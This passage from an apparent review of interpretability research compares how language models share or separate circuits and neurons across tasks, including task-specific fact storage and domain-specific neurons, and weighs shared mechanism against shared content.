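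There was also some transfer between domains. The circuit for parsing a sentence recovered 0.47 of performance on spelling out an expression, and the reverse transfer recovered 0.45. Both tasks require the model to find an item in a short string and produce it or its equivalent. This similarity may matter more here than whether the string is a sentence or an expression. Both scores cover only the first token of each answer. In a check with complete answers, most language circuits did worse on parsing expressions, so first-token scores can make transfer look better than it is.

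Kisako and colleagues conclude that arithmetic and language circuits are largely dissociated. But they caution that low structural overlap doesn't necessarily mean the mechanisms are independent, because a few important edges may support several tasks.

### One fact, several tasks

Low overlap can appear even between tasks that seem most likely to share a mechanism, such as completing "The capital of France is" and picking Paris from four options. Both tasks use the same fact, but Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) argue in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* that language models store facts separately for different tasks.

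They first followed 230 facts through 105 training checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B. If the model kept facts in a single store, a fact it could retrieve on one task should be available on every other task it had learned. In 47.9% of 1,031 fact-task combinations, the fact was not available by the expected checkpoint.

A single store could still produce many of these failures. Suppose each fact has a strength that grows during training, and multiple choice requires a strength of 1 while open questions require a strength of 2. A fact with a strength of 1.5 is then available for multiple choice but not for open questions. Elhelo and colleagues count a task as learned once the model can retrieve 25% of the facts on it, so a fact of middling strength would be counted as evidence against a single store. They also report that facts learned on tasks where the model produces the answer usually became available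 on other tasks, while the reverse was less reliable. A single scale of strength predicts this pattern, which neuropsychologists call a single dissociation, if producing an answer is harder than recognising it.

A statistical test rejected the hypothesis that success depends only on the overall difficulty of the fact and of the task. Their interaction explained 23% of the variation in the final model. This is evidence against the simplest single-store account, but an interaction can also arise because probabilities stop rising near 1. Two well-known facts may both reach that limit on an easy task and differ only on a hard one.

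The second part of the study is about the model's parameters. For each fact and task, Elhelo and colleagues trained a mask to find attention heads and MLP neurons that met three conditions:

- Necessity: removing them destroys the model's ability to retrieve the fact on that task.
- Sufficiency: restoring their activity brings the answer back when meaningless placeholders have replaced "France" in the prompt.
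- Specificity: removing them has little effect on other facts, or on the same fact in other tasks.

They found such parts in three models and for five kinds of fact. This shows that the routes to a fact differ somewhere between tasks, but not that they differ everywhere. The training rewards specificity, so the search avoids parts that several tasks share. If a model kept "Paris" in one store and sent it along a different route for each task, the last stretch of the multiple-choice route would still be necessary and specific to that task. Restoring its activity would also be sufficient, because that activity already carries the answer.

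Another result fits both possibilities. Removing the parts for one task impaired direct answers, but the model largely recovered the fact when it could reason in writing before answering. The fact was therefore still available, either in the stores for other tasks or in a common store that the model could read through other pathways. To tell which, researchers would have to search for parts that are necessary for the same fact in every task, using a training objective that rewards sharing instead of penalising it.

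### Why components and neurons give different answers

Li and Subramani's neuron circuits for different tasks overlapped little, and ablating them mainly harmed their own tasks. This agrees with the separation between domains that Han and colleagues found in neurons. Li and Subramani's circuits of heads and MLP blocks were hardly specific to their tasks, but Han and colleagues did not examine those components.

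Both results can be true because of where the neurons are. Han and colleagues found that the neurons for all four domains were concentrated in the same middle and late layers, with additional language neurons in early layers. A single MLP block in the middle or late layers is therefore likely to contain important neurons for all four domains, and removing it would harm performance in all of them.

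The same tasks therefore group together in the models as in the brain, but the groups are laid out differently. Brain networks occupy different patches of tissue, which is why fMRI can tell them apart. In the models, neurons for different domains lie side by side in the same blocks, so a method as coarse as fMRI could easily have missed the division.

The studies also report similar amounts of overlap among formal-reasoning tasks. Li and Subramani compared Addition and Boolean Logic, which would both count as formal reasoning. The two tasks' neuron circuits had an overlap index of at most 0.19 in every model, and Han and colleagues report an average of 0.14 for formal-reasoning tasks. In both studies, each task depends mostly on its own neurons, and related tasks share a modest additional number.

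The language tasks stand out among neurons (9.9% against 1.0%) but barely among the edges that Hanna and colleagues compared (0.15 against 0.11), which is harder to explain. Edges between MLP blocks that appear in every circuit raise the overlap of all pairs, which makes differences between pairs relatively smaller. The tasks also differ between the studies. Three of the eight language tasks in the larger study concern determiner-noun agreement, so their neurons should overlap more than those for forming plurals and naming categories. Running both methods on the same tasks in the same model would show which explanation matters more.

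### Shared mechanism or shared content

Tasks in one domain have similar subject matter. Emotion tasks mention people and their feelings, and buoyancy tasks mention objects and liquids. Neurons that respond to such content could produce the domain structure even if the tasks shared no reasoning steps.

Han and colleagues tested this by also grouping the tasks by the similarity of their prompts. They scored how well each grouping matched the four domains, from 0 for chance to 1 for perfect agreement. Grouping by neuron overlap scored 0.78, compared with 0.39 for the best measure of similarity in meaning and 0.12 for a measure of shared words. Tasks from the same domain also shared more neurons than the similarity of their prompts would predict. This excess was 0.38 on a standardised scale after a correction for shared words, but only 0.14 after one for the meaning of whole sentences, so similar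 content probably explains part of why tasks from the same domain share neurons.

GPT-2 small handles the language tasks well but fails at the reasoning tasks. The same analysis on this model separated language from the rest but did not clearly separate the kinds of reasoning. Similar words alone are therefore not enough to create the four domains. But this control doesn't show whether the neurons found in a capable model carry out a reasoning step or only promote words for emotions or numbers, because GPT-2 usually preferred the same answer for both prompts in a pair. Attribution patching identifies neurons that change the answer, and a model whose answer hardly changes has few of them.

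The second possibility is serious because the researchers scored neurons only at the last position of the prompt, just before the answer. Neurons that help produce a number there would be important for both addition and multiplication, whatever procedure the model uses for each. But arithmetic and computer-code tasks also shared many neurons, even though the answers to several code tasks are ordinary words, such as "apple" or "win". Number content can't easily explain that overlap, but a common procedure for applying explicit rules could.

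Han and colleagues suggest that separate systems might develop because different computations would interfere with each other if they used the same neurons. Predicting the end of a detective novel, for example, may require logic, an understanding of motives and some physics all at once. Training on one ability could also overwrite another. Because activating neurons uses no extra energy in a language model, they argue, this specialisation can develop without pressure to save energy, whether or not such pressure matters in the brain. Another explanation is that the divisions are already present in human writing, since texts about feelings and texts about equations have different vocabularies and styles. A model trained on such texts could develop human-like divisions even if it didn't need them to reason well.

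To separate mechanism from content, researchers would have to vary them independently. Some of the 46 tasks already make this possible. The altered prompt in one physical task changes the question from which object is easier to stack to which is harder. A logic task changes it from which conclusion is right to which is wrong, and a sorting task changes ascending order to descending. All three changes reverse what the model should choose, but the tasks' contents have almost nothing in common. If the tasks share a mechanism for reversal, some of the same neurons should respond to the change in all three, and activity copied from one task should reverse the answer in another.

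Even if the neurons were different, each domain might have its own copy of the same procedure, like the separate adders for prices and distances. To test this, researchers would have to translate the value that sets the direction of the choice from one domain's neurons to another's and check whether it has the predicted effect there.
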